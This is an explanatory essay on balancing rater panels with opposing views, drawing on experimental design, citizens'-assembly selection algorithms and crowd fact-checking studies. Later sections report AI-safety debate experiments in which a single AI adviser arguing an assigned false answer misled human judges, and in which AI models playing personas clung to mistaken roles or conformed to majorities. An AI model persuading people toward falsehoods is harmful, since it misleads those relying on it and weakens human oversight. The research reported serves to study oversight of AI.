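Balancing a panel on the cap alone doesn't guarantee balance on other questions. Suppose all five supporters in a pool of ten put existing tenants first, and so do two of the five opponents, who oppose the cap because they dislike price controls. The pool splits 5 to 5 on building but 7 to 3 on tenants. If both effects have a strength of 1, the building effect cancels and the tenants effect leaves a bias of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A page that puts existing tenants first scores 0.4 too high and an equally good page that puts future tenants first scores 0.4 too low, a gap of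 0.8.

The problem would be much smaller in the city in the table. If the officials drew half the pool at random from supporters and half from opponents, about 55% of raters would put existing tenants first, which leaves a bias of 0.1. The split on the other two lines of disagreement would be closer to even. Balancing the pool on the main question removes most of the imbalance on the other lines when people's reasons closely match their conclusion.

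When the effects add up, a pool of five people whose answers all favour the cap and five whose answers all go against it removes the bias on every line at once. But the officials would not learn which line matters, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a set of lecture slides by Rocke (2025), gives the example of a chemical process that runs either at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst or at 200 degrees with 1.5%. If the yield changes, nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed it. Likewise, if the two groups of raters score a page four points apart, the cause could be their views on building, tenants, prices or any mixture of these.

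Marginal balance can fail when the effects interact, meaning that a rater's reaction on one line depends on their position on another. For example, readers who agree with part of a page may forgive the rest. Suppose raters take two points off a page that matches neither of their views on building and tenants, and otherwise score it fairly. Two pages both deserve a 6. Both recommend the cap and argue that building won't slow, but one puts existing tenants first and the other puts future tenants first. Each pool below is evenly split on building and evenly split on tenants.

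| Who is in the pool | Page putting existing tenants first | Page putting future tenants first |
|---|---|---|
| Half expect no slowdown and put existing tenants first; half expect a slowdown and put future tenants first | 5 | 6 |
| Half expect no slowdown and put future tenants first; half expect a slowdown and put existing tenants first | 6 | 5 |
| A quarter in each of the four combinations | 5.5 | 5.5 |

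Only the last pool, which has equal numbers of raters in every combination of positions (joint balance), ranks the pages correctly. Both pages still score half a point too low because raters in this example only take points off, but the loss is equal, so the ranking is unaffected.

There is little direct evidence on whether raters' reactions add up or interact. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people most often wanted to consult an adviser that shared their reasons but rejected their preferred option. If sharing reasons and sharing the preferred option each had a positive effect, and the two effects simply added up, people would have most often wanted the adviser that shared both. However, choosing an adviser isn't the same as scoring its advice.

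The officials could test for an interaction themselves, but they would need many raters. With 80 people spread equally over the combinations, and scores that vary by 1.5 points within each, the estimated interaction on one page has a typical error of 0.67 points. They would probably notice a two-point interaction, like the one in the table, but would probably miss a one-point interaction.

### Using half of the combinations

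Each line of disagreement doubles the number of combinations, so three lines give 8, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. With ten raters for each combination, the officials would need 80 people for three lines and 10,240 for ten.

Engineers who test many machine settings at once have the same problem, and often test only a chosen fraction of the combinations. Box and Hunter (1961) pictured the eight combinations of three settings with two options each as the corners of a cube. The officials could recruit from four corners, no two of which share an edge.

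| Would the cap slow building? | Who comes first? | May the state set prices? | Position on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Existing tenants | Yes | For |
| No | Future tenants | No | Against |
| Yes | Existing tenants | No | Against |
| Yes | Future tenants | Yes | Against |

The four raters split two to two on each line. Each of the four combinations of views on any two lines also appears exactly once, so interactions between two lines cancel in the average too. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its statistics handbook that properly chosen fractions of two-level designs have both properties, which it calls balanced and orthogonal.

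In the smaller pool, everyone who accepts price-setting has answers on building and tenants that both favor the cap or both oppose it, while everyone who rejects price-setting has one answer on each side. If the people who accept price-setting score a page one point higher, the officials can't tell whether those raters like the page's view of the state or whether people whose other two answers agree score more generously.

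An effect that depends on all three answers at once also remains in the average. Raters' position on the cap is such an effect, and three of the four groups oppose the cap. If raters also react to the recommendation itself with a strength of 1, a page in favour of the cap loses half a point on average and a page against it gains half a point. Using the other four combinations of answers instead would reverse the bias, because three of those groups support the cap and one opposes it. Engineers deal with this kind of problem by running the missing half of the combinations. In a NIST example with four settings, the experimenter adds eight runs to the original eight and can then estimate the interactions separately.

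With three lines of disagreement, the officials can cover all eight combinations. If they recruit five people for each, they can assign every page to one person from each combination. The 32 pages then need 256 readings, or six or seven for each of the 40 raters. The half design is more useful with four lines, where it cuts the readers per page from 16 to eight, or when the raters are experts who charge by the hour.

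### Finding people with rare combinations

The harder part of joint balance is recruiting. To find ten raters with a combination of views that 5% of residents hold, the officials must screen about 200 people on average. Screening exactly 200 would give them slightly better than an even chance of finding ten, and a 90% chance would require about 280. Four of the eight combinations in the city are this rare, so the officials would have to keep screening until they had enough raters for all four.

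Sorting errors also accumulate across questions. If three questions each put 10% of people on the wrong side, independently of one another, only 73% of raters are recorded in the correct combination (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The proportion is lower in a rare combination, because many of the people listed there actually belong to more common ones.

The officials could instead choose residents at random and give each combination's average equal weight. In this city, a random sample of 80 would include, on average, 32 people from the largest combination and 4 from each of the smallest. The reweighted average would be as precise as one from a jointly balanced pool of about 48 people. This requires far less screening, but four people would supply an eighth of every score.

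*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, a 2024 paper on choosing citizens' panels, points out that quotas on all the combinations soon become too numerous to meet, and suggests setting quotas on only some of them. The officials might expect views on building and on tenants to interact, since a slowdown matters most to people who care about future tenants. They could fill the four combinations of views on building and tenants equally and require only an even split on price-setting.

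### How citizens' assemblies meet many quotas at once

Organisers of citizens' assemblies are experienced at balancing a group along many lines. These assemblies are panels of randomly chosen residents who discuss a policy and make recommendations. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers usually fill a panel. They invite thousands of people at random, and typically 2% to 5% accept. Some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others, so the volunteers don't resemble the population. The organisers then set a minimum and maximum for each characteristic, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and choose volunteers who together meet every quota.

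These quotas apply to one characteristic at a time. As *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out, a panel with the right number of women and of young people may still have too few young women.

Even when each quota covers only one question, the quotas are hard to meet together, because each person counts towards a quota on every question. If the officials need one more rater who expects building to slow and one more who would put future tenants first, a person who expects a slowdown but puts existing tenants first meets the first need but may take the panel over its quota for people who favour existing tenants. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, under widely accepted assumptions, no method can always quickly find a panel that meets every quota.

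The older method, LEGACY, picks people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seem unlikely to break a quota later. It usually finds a panel but gives volunteers very unequal chances of selection. In one of the ten real assemblies studied, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but some had a chance of 0.03% or less. These tended to be people with several characteristics that were common among the volunteers.

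Their own method, LEXIMIN, works out a lottery over whole panels:

1. Start with a few panels that meet every quota.
2. Find the lottery among them that makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, and add it.
4. Repeat until no panel would help, then draw one panel from the lottery.

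In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer to 2.6%. The calculation took 67 minutes, compared with seven minutes or less for each of the other nine assemblies. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers listed 1,000 panels and picked one by drawing three digits with lottery machines, so volunteers could look up their own chances and watch the draw.

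The officials could use the same software with different quotas. An assembly's quotas follow the population, while a balanced pool needs half of its raters on each side of every line of disagreement. For 40 raters, the quotas would require 20 who want the cap, 20 who expect building to slow, 20 who put existing tenants first and 20 who accept price-setting. An equal chance of selection matters less here than in an assembly, where a seat gives someone political influence. But if a method almost never picks people with a certain mixture of views, their judgments will be missing from every score.

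Quotas also don't ensure balance along lines the officials didn't think of. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) tested this on data from 86 real assembly lotteries. They removed the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, ran several selection methods, and calculated how often the panel still met the removed quotas. For many characteristics, LEXIMIN had no chance of meeting them, because it draws from a small set of panels, none of which met them.

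Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, makes every valid panel equally likely. In principle, it draws people at random, checks the quotas, and starts again if the panel fails. The software gets the same result faster, and drew a panel within 20 minutes in 78 of the 86 cases. Its panels met the missing quotas more often, though sometimes the chance was still tiny. They also contained more distinct combinations, scoring 0.91 on a scaled count, compared with 0.82 for LEXIMIN. When de Azevedo and Gölz combined the two approaches, aiming for LEXIMIN's individual chances but making the choice of panel as random as possible, the count stayed at 0.91.

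So if the officials have overlooked a line of disagreement, such as distrust of AI, the more random method is more likely to split the panel reasonably on it. The split may still be uneven. If 70% of the candidates distrust AI, a random choice will tend to reproduce that majority.

### How American opinions line up

Political conflict would be easier to balance if it ran along a single line from left to right. The data in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* allow a rough test of whether it does, because each participant gave a position on four of the 20 issues. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which people's answers differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most.

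The main direction of disagreement ran from liberal to conservative, but the second accounted for almost as much variation. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to the second direction than to the first. Some self-described liberals fell in the conservative half and some conservatives in the liberal half, with moderates spread across both. A pool with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives might therefore split on unions only a little more evenly than a random sample would.

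Other results in the same data support the view that people disagree along a single line. After the researchers coded every answer as liberal or conservative, all 190 correlations between pairs of the twenty issues were positive. If opinions on the issues were unrelated, about half the correlations would be negative.

Each participant answered questions on only four issues, which limits both findings. On average only about 235 people answered any given pair of questions, so the individual correlations are rough. The researchers say the unanswered questions produced artificial clusters in their chart, and they may also have made the main direction look weaker than it is. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers, but that is weak evidence of independent opinions, since 87.5% would do so if they answered four questions by tossing a coin.

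For the rent cap, a rater's party label may help the officials a little on each of the three lines of disagreement, but they still need to ask about all three.

### More than two options

The minister may have more than two choices. Suppose the officials are comparing pages that recommend a rent cap, a subsidy for building new flats, or no change. "Opposite" then has no clear meaning, because a supporter of the cap disagrees both with people who want the subsidy and with people who want no change.

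For a question with three options, the natural extension is a pool with a third of the raters behind each. If agreement adds 1.5 points and disagreement subtracts 1.5, a page recommending any one option loses 0.5 points on average, because two-thirds of the pool disagree with it. This treats the three recommendations alike, but a page that sets out all the options without choosing loses nothing, which gives it an unfair advantage of half a point. With five options the advantage would be 0.9 points. To correct this, the officials could average the scores from each page's supporters and from everyone else separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages.

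Equal thirds can also give misleading results when raters choose between two pages. Suppose each third of the pool ranks the options as follows.

| Main concern | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping tenants | Cap | Subsidy | No change |
| Avoiding price controls | Subsidy | No change | Cap |
| Avoiding public spending | No change | Cap | Subsidy |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer the cap to the subsidy, two-thirds prefer the subsidy to no change, and two-thirds prefer no change to the cap. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the 18th century that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. If the pages are equally good and raters follow their preferences, the page for the cap beats the page for the subsidy but loses to the page for no change. An AI system could therefore win or lose the contract depending on which rival it happened to face.

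Scores would avoid this problem here, because each option is ranked first by a third of the pool, second by another third and last by the remaining third. The officials could also correct the head-to-head choices by recruiting equal numbers of raters for each of the six possible rankings, which would make every contest a tie. But this gets harder with more options, since four options have 24 possible rankings and five have 120.

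Pairing each rater with someone who holds the exact reverse ranking is cheaper and also produces a tie between any two options. But if the officials used only one ranking (cap, subsidy, no change) and its reverse, the subsidy would be everyone's second choice. Raters who score a second choice almost as highly as a first would then put the subsidy page ahead of the others.

Some sets of options have a natural order, such as limits of 2%, 5% and 10% on yearly rent rises. If people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences can't form a cycle in which every option loses to another. The officials can then sort raters by whether they want a tighter or looser limit than the page recommends. A pool that is evenly split on a page recommending 5% may be lopsided on one recommending 2%, so they would need to choose raters separately for each page.

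The rules for combining scores are also affected. Taking the lowest score is as easy with three sides as with two, but a rule based on the smallest gap needs a definition of the gap. One option is the highest score minus the lowest, which leaves out the middle score.

### Who chooses the lines

Somebody has to choose building, tenants and price-setting as the lines, and this choice can determine the result. Suppose people want the cap only if all three answers favour it. A jointly balanced pool then has one supporter for every seven opponents. If raters react to the recommendation with a strength of 1, a page for the cap loses 0.75 points and an equally good page against it gains 0.75. If any one favourable answer were enough to make people want the cap, the same method would give seven supporters for every opponent.

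Adding a quota for the cap itself doesn't fully solve this. If supporting the cap requires a favourable answer on all three lines, the half of the pool that supports it fills every place for favourable answers. The other half must then reject all three, so a pool balanced on the cap and on each reason again leaves out the people between the two extremes.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, the researchers chose the line of disagreement for each issue in advance by picking one question from past surveys that captured the main dispute. A strong argument for choosing early is that anyone can inspect the question and object to it before the ratings come in.

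A line may still measure something other than its name suggests. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 AI models. One of them, the Political Compass, has a social scale meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian. The models' scores on this scale had almost no correlation with their scores for authority on another questionnaire (0.05), but a clear negative correlation with cultural progressivism (−0.64). People might answer differently from AI models, so this is only a warning. The officials' question about price-setting could pick up dislike of landlords instead of views about the state. They could check this by also asking about limits on bus fares or energy bills.

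The other approach is to infer the lines from ratings, as Community Notes does with its single line. Adding lines to its formula means giving each rater and note a position on each one. This approach can reveal a disagreement that nobody expected, but the officials can't use it to recruit raters until people have rated something. It also finds only lines on which the raters differ, so if 38 of 40 people put existing tenants first, the scores will show almost no sign of a dispute about future tenants.

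The officials can use both approaches at different stages. Before recruiting, they could invite tenants' groups, landlords and builders to submit short statements about rents, ask a few hundred residents to agree or disagree with each one, and see which statements divide people and which answers tend to occur together. They would publish the lines of disagreement they chose and the sorting questions before anyone read a page. After the ratings, they could compare the ratings of people who gave the same answers on every line. If those raters still fell into two camps that consistently liked different pages, the officials would have missed a line, and they could ask the raters what it was.

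## Experiments with opposed raters where the right answer is known

The officials can test whether a balanced pool is even-handed by showing it a mirrored pair and seeing whether the two pages tie, but they can't test its accuracy because nobody knows what score a page about the rent cap deserves. Several groups of researchers have avoided this problem by asking people with opposing views about factual claims, which specialists can check. The researchers can then see how often each side is right and whether mixing the sides helps.

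### Balanced crowds and fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether small groups of ordinary people could do the work of professional fact-checkers. The researchers used 207 of the articles Facebook gave them, which its software had picked out because they were widely shared, looked misleading, or dealt with civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers read every article and researched its main claim online. The 1,128 ordinary participants, Americans from Mechanical Turk, each read only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds on each. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as how accurate, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings.

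To build balanced crowds, the researchers sorted participants by the party they preferred. For each article, they randomly drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from its raters, and repeated the draw 1,000 times for each crowd size from two to 26.

The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) only 49% of the time. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. A balanced crowd of eight people who also saw the publisher's web address had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating. A crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66, which is higher than the average between two fact-checkers, even though the crowd had read only two sentences per article.

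The comparison slightly favors the crowd. The 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings, while the 0.62 compares one individual with another. If the three are equally reliable, the crowd's correlation with their average will be 3 ÷ √(3 + 6 × 0.62), or 1.16, times its correlation with one of them. The crowd's 0.66 therefore amounts to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is slightly below 0.62 but still a good result for 36 seconds' work.

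Crowds of 26 Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers significantly more than crowds of 26 Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds of the same size. In this study, the balanced crowd therefore seemed to do about as well as the better party, without anyone having to know in advance which party that was. Allen and colleagues think the less accurate raters did little harm because their errors were partly random and cancelled out. Balance was a disadvantage in smaller crowds, though, since Democratic crowds needed only about half as many people as balanced ones to match the professionals' agreement with one another.

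The study doesn't show that a balanced crowd beats an ordinary one. About 54% of participants preferred the Democrats, so a crowd without quotas would have been nearly balanced. In the minister's city, where 70% want the cap, quotas would change the pool much more. Allen and colleagues note that the two American parties are close in size, and warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods over the objections of a marginalised group.

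Some of the Democrats' advantage may also reflect agreement with the fact-checkers rather than greater accuracy. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers were biased. If those Republicans are right, the study would count some agreement with that bias as accuracy. But Republicans also agreed less with the fact-checkers on articles unrelated to politics. The researchers repeated the main analysis using four journalists' ratings as the standard, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with those of the three fact-checkers. All seven check or report news for a living, however, so they could still share a bias.

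### A harder test with fresh stories

Sanderson and Tucker (2021) got a less favourable result in *A Modest Ox*. Each day they chose the most popular new articles from websites known to publish false stories. About 90 American adults and a group of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. Over 39 days, members of the public made 12,883 judgments of 135 articles. The researchers took the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer.

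A single fact-checker agreed with the other fact-checkers' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Crowds stayed below 63%, whether the researchers drew them at random or balanced them by ideology. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best crowd results came from software that learned how to combine the answers. It reached 68% on a set of articles where the professionals scored 69.4%.

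Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. Their articles all came from unreliable sites, while Allen and colleagues' set included mainstream news, which ordinary people judge better. They collected judgments before anyone had published a fact-check, while many articles in the earlier study were months or years old. And their participants received the whole article, not just the headline and opening sentence. The two studies also used different measures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

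A newly written page about the rent cap is probably more like the fresh articles than the old ones, because nobody has checked it and its readers can't have heard from a newspaper that its main figure is wrong. Balancing a crowd can stop one side's preference from deciding the verdict, but it can't supply a fact that neither side knows. Sanderson and Tucker's crowds may have been limited more by missing facts than by imbalance, which would explain why the balanced ones did no better than about 63%.

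### Believers and sceptics judging claims about COVID-19

AI safety researchers study people with opposing views to learn whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Rahman and colleagues tested it with the 68 judges they had found among 650 candidates. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

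The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They first answered true or false. In 448 sessions they then followed a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model GPT-4o and could ask questions. In another 448 they questioned a single copy, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it, whether right or wrong. Then they answered again.

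| Judges' general view | Correct before and after a single adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All judges | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points from the debates. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but they are comparing final scores after a debate with final scores after advice from a single adviser. Debate beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, mainly because mainstream judges did badly with the single adviser.

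Rahman and colleagues report two conflicting p-values for the 4.7-point gap among sceptics. In the caption to their main chart, the p-value is below 0.01, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally good. In the text, they report 0.2 and describe the gap as not statistically significant. A rough calculation supports the figure in the text, because with 216 debate sessions and 221 single-adviser sessions, the gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that debate beat a single adviser for mainstream judges, but only weak evidence that it did for sceptics.

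The sessions with a single adviser matter more for the rent cap, because the minister's page argues for one side. When the adviser argued for the true answer, judges were right 84% of the time afterwards. When it argued for the false one, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Balancing the panel can't cancel this bias, because both groups followed the adviser when it was wrong. After those sessions, 29% of the mainstream judges' answers and 47% of the sceptics' were right, so an evenly split pool would have backed the false answer.

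Prior views still had some effect. When the adviser argued against their starting answer, half of the judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it, as did 75% of those who had started with the wrong one. True arguments were therefore more persuasive than false ones, but judges on both sides changed their minds more readily than the earlier experiments with one-sided texts might suggest. Those experiments mostly measured how good people thought an argument was, while Rahman and colleagues measured whether it changed their answer.

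The two groups were also less opposed than one would expect from their labels. Before they heard any argument, the sceptics were only two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges. Someone who distrusts vaccines can still know that COVID-19 is more dangerous in pregnancy. The researchers had sorted people by their general outlook on the pandemic, which is a poor guide to their view of a particular claim, just as a party label is a poor guide to someone's view of rent caps.

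Debate may also have benefited from the order of the study. All 68 judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates. These judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. They were right 63.2% of the time before each debate, barely more than the 61.4% in the earlier sessions, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at following an argument.

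### Pools in which half the people start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to building a balanced pool. They wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten scientific topics, such as supersonic aircraft, each with one true and one false claim. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that scientists have or have never captured an image of a black hole. When too many people gave one answer, the researchers removed some of them at random, so that roughly half the participants in each part of the study held the false general belief. They analysed answers from 507 people in total.

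Each person then chose between two more specific claims on the same topic, read a short debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Among the 92 people in the basic version, the share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group who questioned a single AI adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| General belief at the start | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
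|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Before the debate, this nearly even pool was less accurate than a coin toss. People with the false general belief were wrong about the specific claim 80% of the time, while those with the true belief were right only 62% of the time. If 100 people split evenly between the two beliefs had voted, about 41 would have picked the true claim, so the false one would have won. The false belief influenced its holders more than the true belief influenced theirs. An average of scores stays biased for the same reason when the two sides' biases differ in strength.

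After the debate, about 57 of the 100 would be right. The same figures show roughly how much balance matters. If 78% of the pool started with the false belief, the vote would be close to a tie, and with a larger share the false claim would win. A pool that was 70% mistaken would still narrowly choose the truth after a debate, although the true claim would have got only about a third of the votes before it. This assumes that every claim is equally hard, and in practice some debates probably misled most of the people who read them.

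The low starting accuracy was probably partly due to chance. Two other groups in the study also answered the same question before and after a debate, and both started close to 50%. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain of about ten points is a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points in the basic version.

The first question also sorted people imperfectly. Across the human experiments, a person's general belief matched their answer on the specific claim about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

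### Voting on the answer

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues simulated group votes by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and combining their answers. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after, the highest final figure for people in the study.

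Most of this improvement came from the debates, not from the voting. A majority vote among three independent people who are each right 59% of the time will be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is thin. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups and the simple majority in 45. The weighted vote had also been two groups ahead before the debate.

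Group makeup mattered far more than the voting rule. A group of three can't be evenly balanced, so the researchers made 36 groups in which most members had started with the true general belief and 36 in which most had started with the false one.

| Majority of the group started with | Right by simple majority after the debate | Right by weighted vote after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| The true belief | 83% | 86% |
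| The false belief | 42% | 44% |

With one more mistaken member, a group can go from usually right to usually wrong. This is good evidence that the mix of raters affects accuracy as well as even-handedness. If the officials asked three people about the rent cap, the verdict would depend heavily on which side had two of them. They could ask an even number of people and average the scores, but Carro and colleagues didn't test panels with equal numbers from each side.

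### Separate ratings or discussion

In another part of the study, discussion made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate. Groups of two to four people read a debate, answered separately, and then discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, without having to agree. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 66 to 71 with the discussion. When one person discussed the claim with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that chance could explain, and confidence rose by about five points.

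In this study, a short conversation had no detectable benefit once people had read both sides and answered separately. The results don't show that voting beats discussion, because the 65.3% is the share of groups that were right, the 62.2% is the share of individuals, and some of the votes came from people who later took part in the discussions.

According to Carro and colleagues, *The wisdom of partisan crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found that social influence made groups of political partisans more accurate and less polarised. Allen and colleagues cite this study and two others to support the view that crowds do better than individuals, whether or not the crowds are politically mixed, and that mixed crowds do better than one-party crowds. Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one-minute conversations in small groups produced better answers than averaging separate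 answers.

The studies' results may differ because they asked for different kinds of answers. Much of the research on the wisdom of crowds uses numerical estimates, so someone who hears that others guessed higher can move part of the way towards them. Carro and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two options, so they couldn't move part of the way. They had also just read both sides' arguments, which may have left their fellow judges with little to add. Scores out of 10 for a page of advice are more like estimates, so discussion might help the officials' raters more than it helped those participants. Discussion might also expose the raters to the social pressure that seems to have swayed Gothenburg's lay judges. Comparing private scores from before and after discussion, as in the medical panels, wouldn't show whether the raters had moved towards the truth.

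If the officials want to weight scores by confidence, they should use the confidence that people report before any discussion. In Carro and colleagues' study, 61% of people who had read a debate were right overall, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or above. Confidence was somewhat informative, but only 28% of the answers were that confident.

The adviser's format also affects how accurate people's confidence is. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Their judges scored 0.231 after debates but 0.335 after hearing a single, one-sided adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%. This is a reason to be cautious about weighting raters by confidence when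 they have read a page arguing only for the cap.

### AI models playing the two sides

Finding landlords who will read eight pages about housing is slow and expensive. The officials might prefer to tell one AI model to answer as a landlord and another to answer as a tenant. Rahman and colleagues tried something similar. They gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, sex, politics, other details and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same kinds of debate.

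These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judge was imitating and 77.3% when they didn't. The people were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. The researchers concluded that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI.

But better answers don't make the AI model a better stand-in for the person. With a persona, it gave the same verdict as the human judge after 66.1% of debates, slightly less than the 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time will agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the imitation added only about five points. A balanced pool needs raters who react as landlords and tenants do, including in their mistakes, and an AI landlord that is more accurate than real landlords doesn't provide that.

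Carro and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their AI judges already had enough knowledge to do without a debate. The judges picked the true claim about 80% of the time without any instructions about what to believe, so the researchers told some models to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. The table compares people with Claude Sonnet 4, the model the researchers tested most.

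| General belief | People before and after a debate | Claude Sonnet 4 before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

The AI model followed its assigned role too closely. Its general belief matched its specific answer 87% of the time, averaged over the experiments that used such instructions, compared with 67% for people. Debate led many of the mistaken people to correct themselves, but it made the model slightly less accurate when it was playing a mistaken person. Averaged over both beliefs, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%. Four other models given the same instructions improved, two of them by statistically significant amounts (GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10). The instructions may have confused the models, because they asked each one to answer from its assigned point of view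 and also to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. An official who used such a model to play a landlord might get an exaggerated version that rejects every page in favour of the cap, however good the page is.

Adding more AI judges didn't help either, as panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of copies of the same model, outvoted members tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their own answer was right than when it was wrong. When the researchers required three copies to reach a consensus, the share of panels that were right fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

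Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models from different companies, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personas, so the study can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personas. The result still favours using models from several companies over several copies of one model.

Models from different companies, including the AI graders of political answers, may share biases from similar training text. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) asked nine models from eight laboratories to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales such as economic and social policy. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gara warns that this shows only that the ratings are repeatable, because comparing the models with one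 another would not reveal a bias they all share.

A pilot in the same study supports the warning. Having one model score the parties again from cited documents, instead of from what it had learned in training, changed the scores more than switching to a different model did. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, and Gara hasn't yet compared the models' ratings with those of human experts.

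Suppose the officials ask five models to play landlords and five to play tenants. If all ten learned from the same articles that rent caps always reduce building, the models playing tenants might concede the point when most real tenants would dispute it. The panel would look balanced because its instructions were. To check, the officials could have a few real landlords and tenants score some of the same pages, then compare the gap between the two sides among people with the gap among models.

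### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a balanced pool with an unbalanced one on open-ended advice. Allen and colleagues came closest by using both balanced and one-party crowds, but their participants judged whether news was accurate. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers from each side but counted each judge's answers separately instead of pooling them. Carro and colleagues varied the majority in their groups of three, but only for claims with two possible answers, one of them right.

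Carro and colleagues explain why the missing experiment is difficult. Subjects on which people have strong views, such as politics, often have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers can't score the judges. People tend to have weak views or none on subjects with a clear answer. Carro and colleagues chose topics of this kind, and say that studying contested subjects would need different measures, such as bias and fairness. COVID-19 is one of the rare subjects with both strong opinions and checkable claims.

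The officials could partly fill the gap by borrowing Allen and colleagues' method of drawing many crowds from one set of ratings. They would commission pages of advice for several fictional cities, and a specialist would plant serious mistakes in half the pages and record where they are. Then 50 supporters and 50 opponents of rent caps would score every page. From the scores of these same 100 people, the officials could draw thousands of pools of ten, some split 5 to 5, some 7 to 3 and some entirely from one side. They could then count how often each kind of pool ranked a sound page above a flawed one that recommended the opposite.

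Such a test would show whether balanced pools are better at noticing mistakes when a page's recommendation pleases one side and annoys the other, but not whether they are better at judging the recommendation itself. A specialist can say that a page misstates a study's findings on building, but the teacher and the surveyor, who agree on the facts, would still disagree about whether to cap rents.
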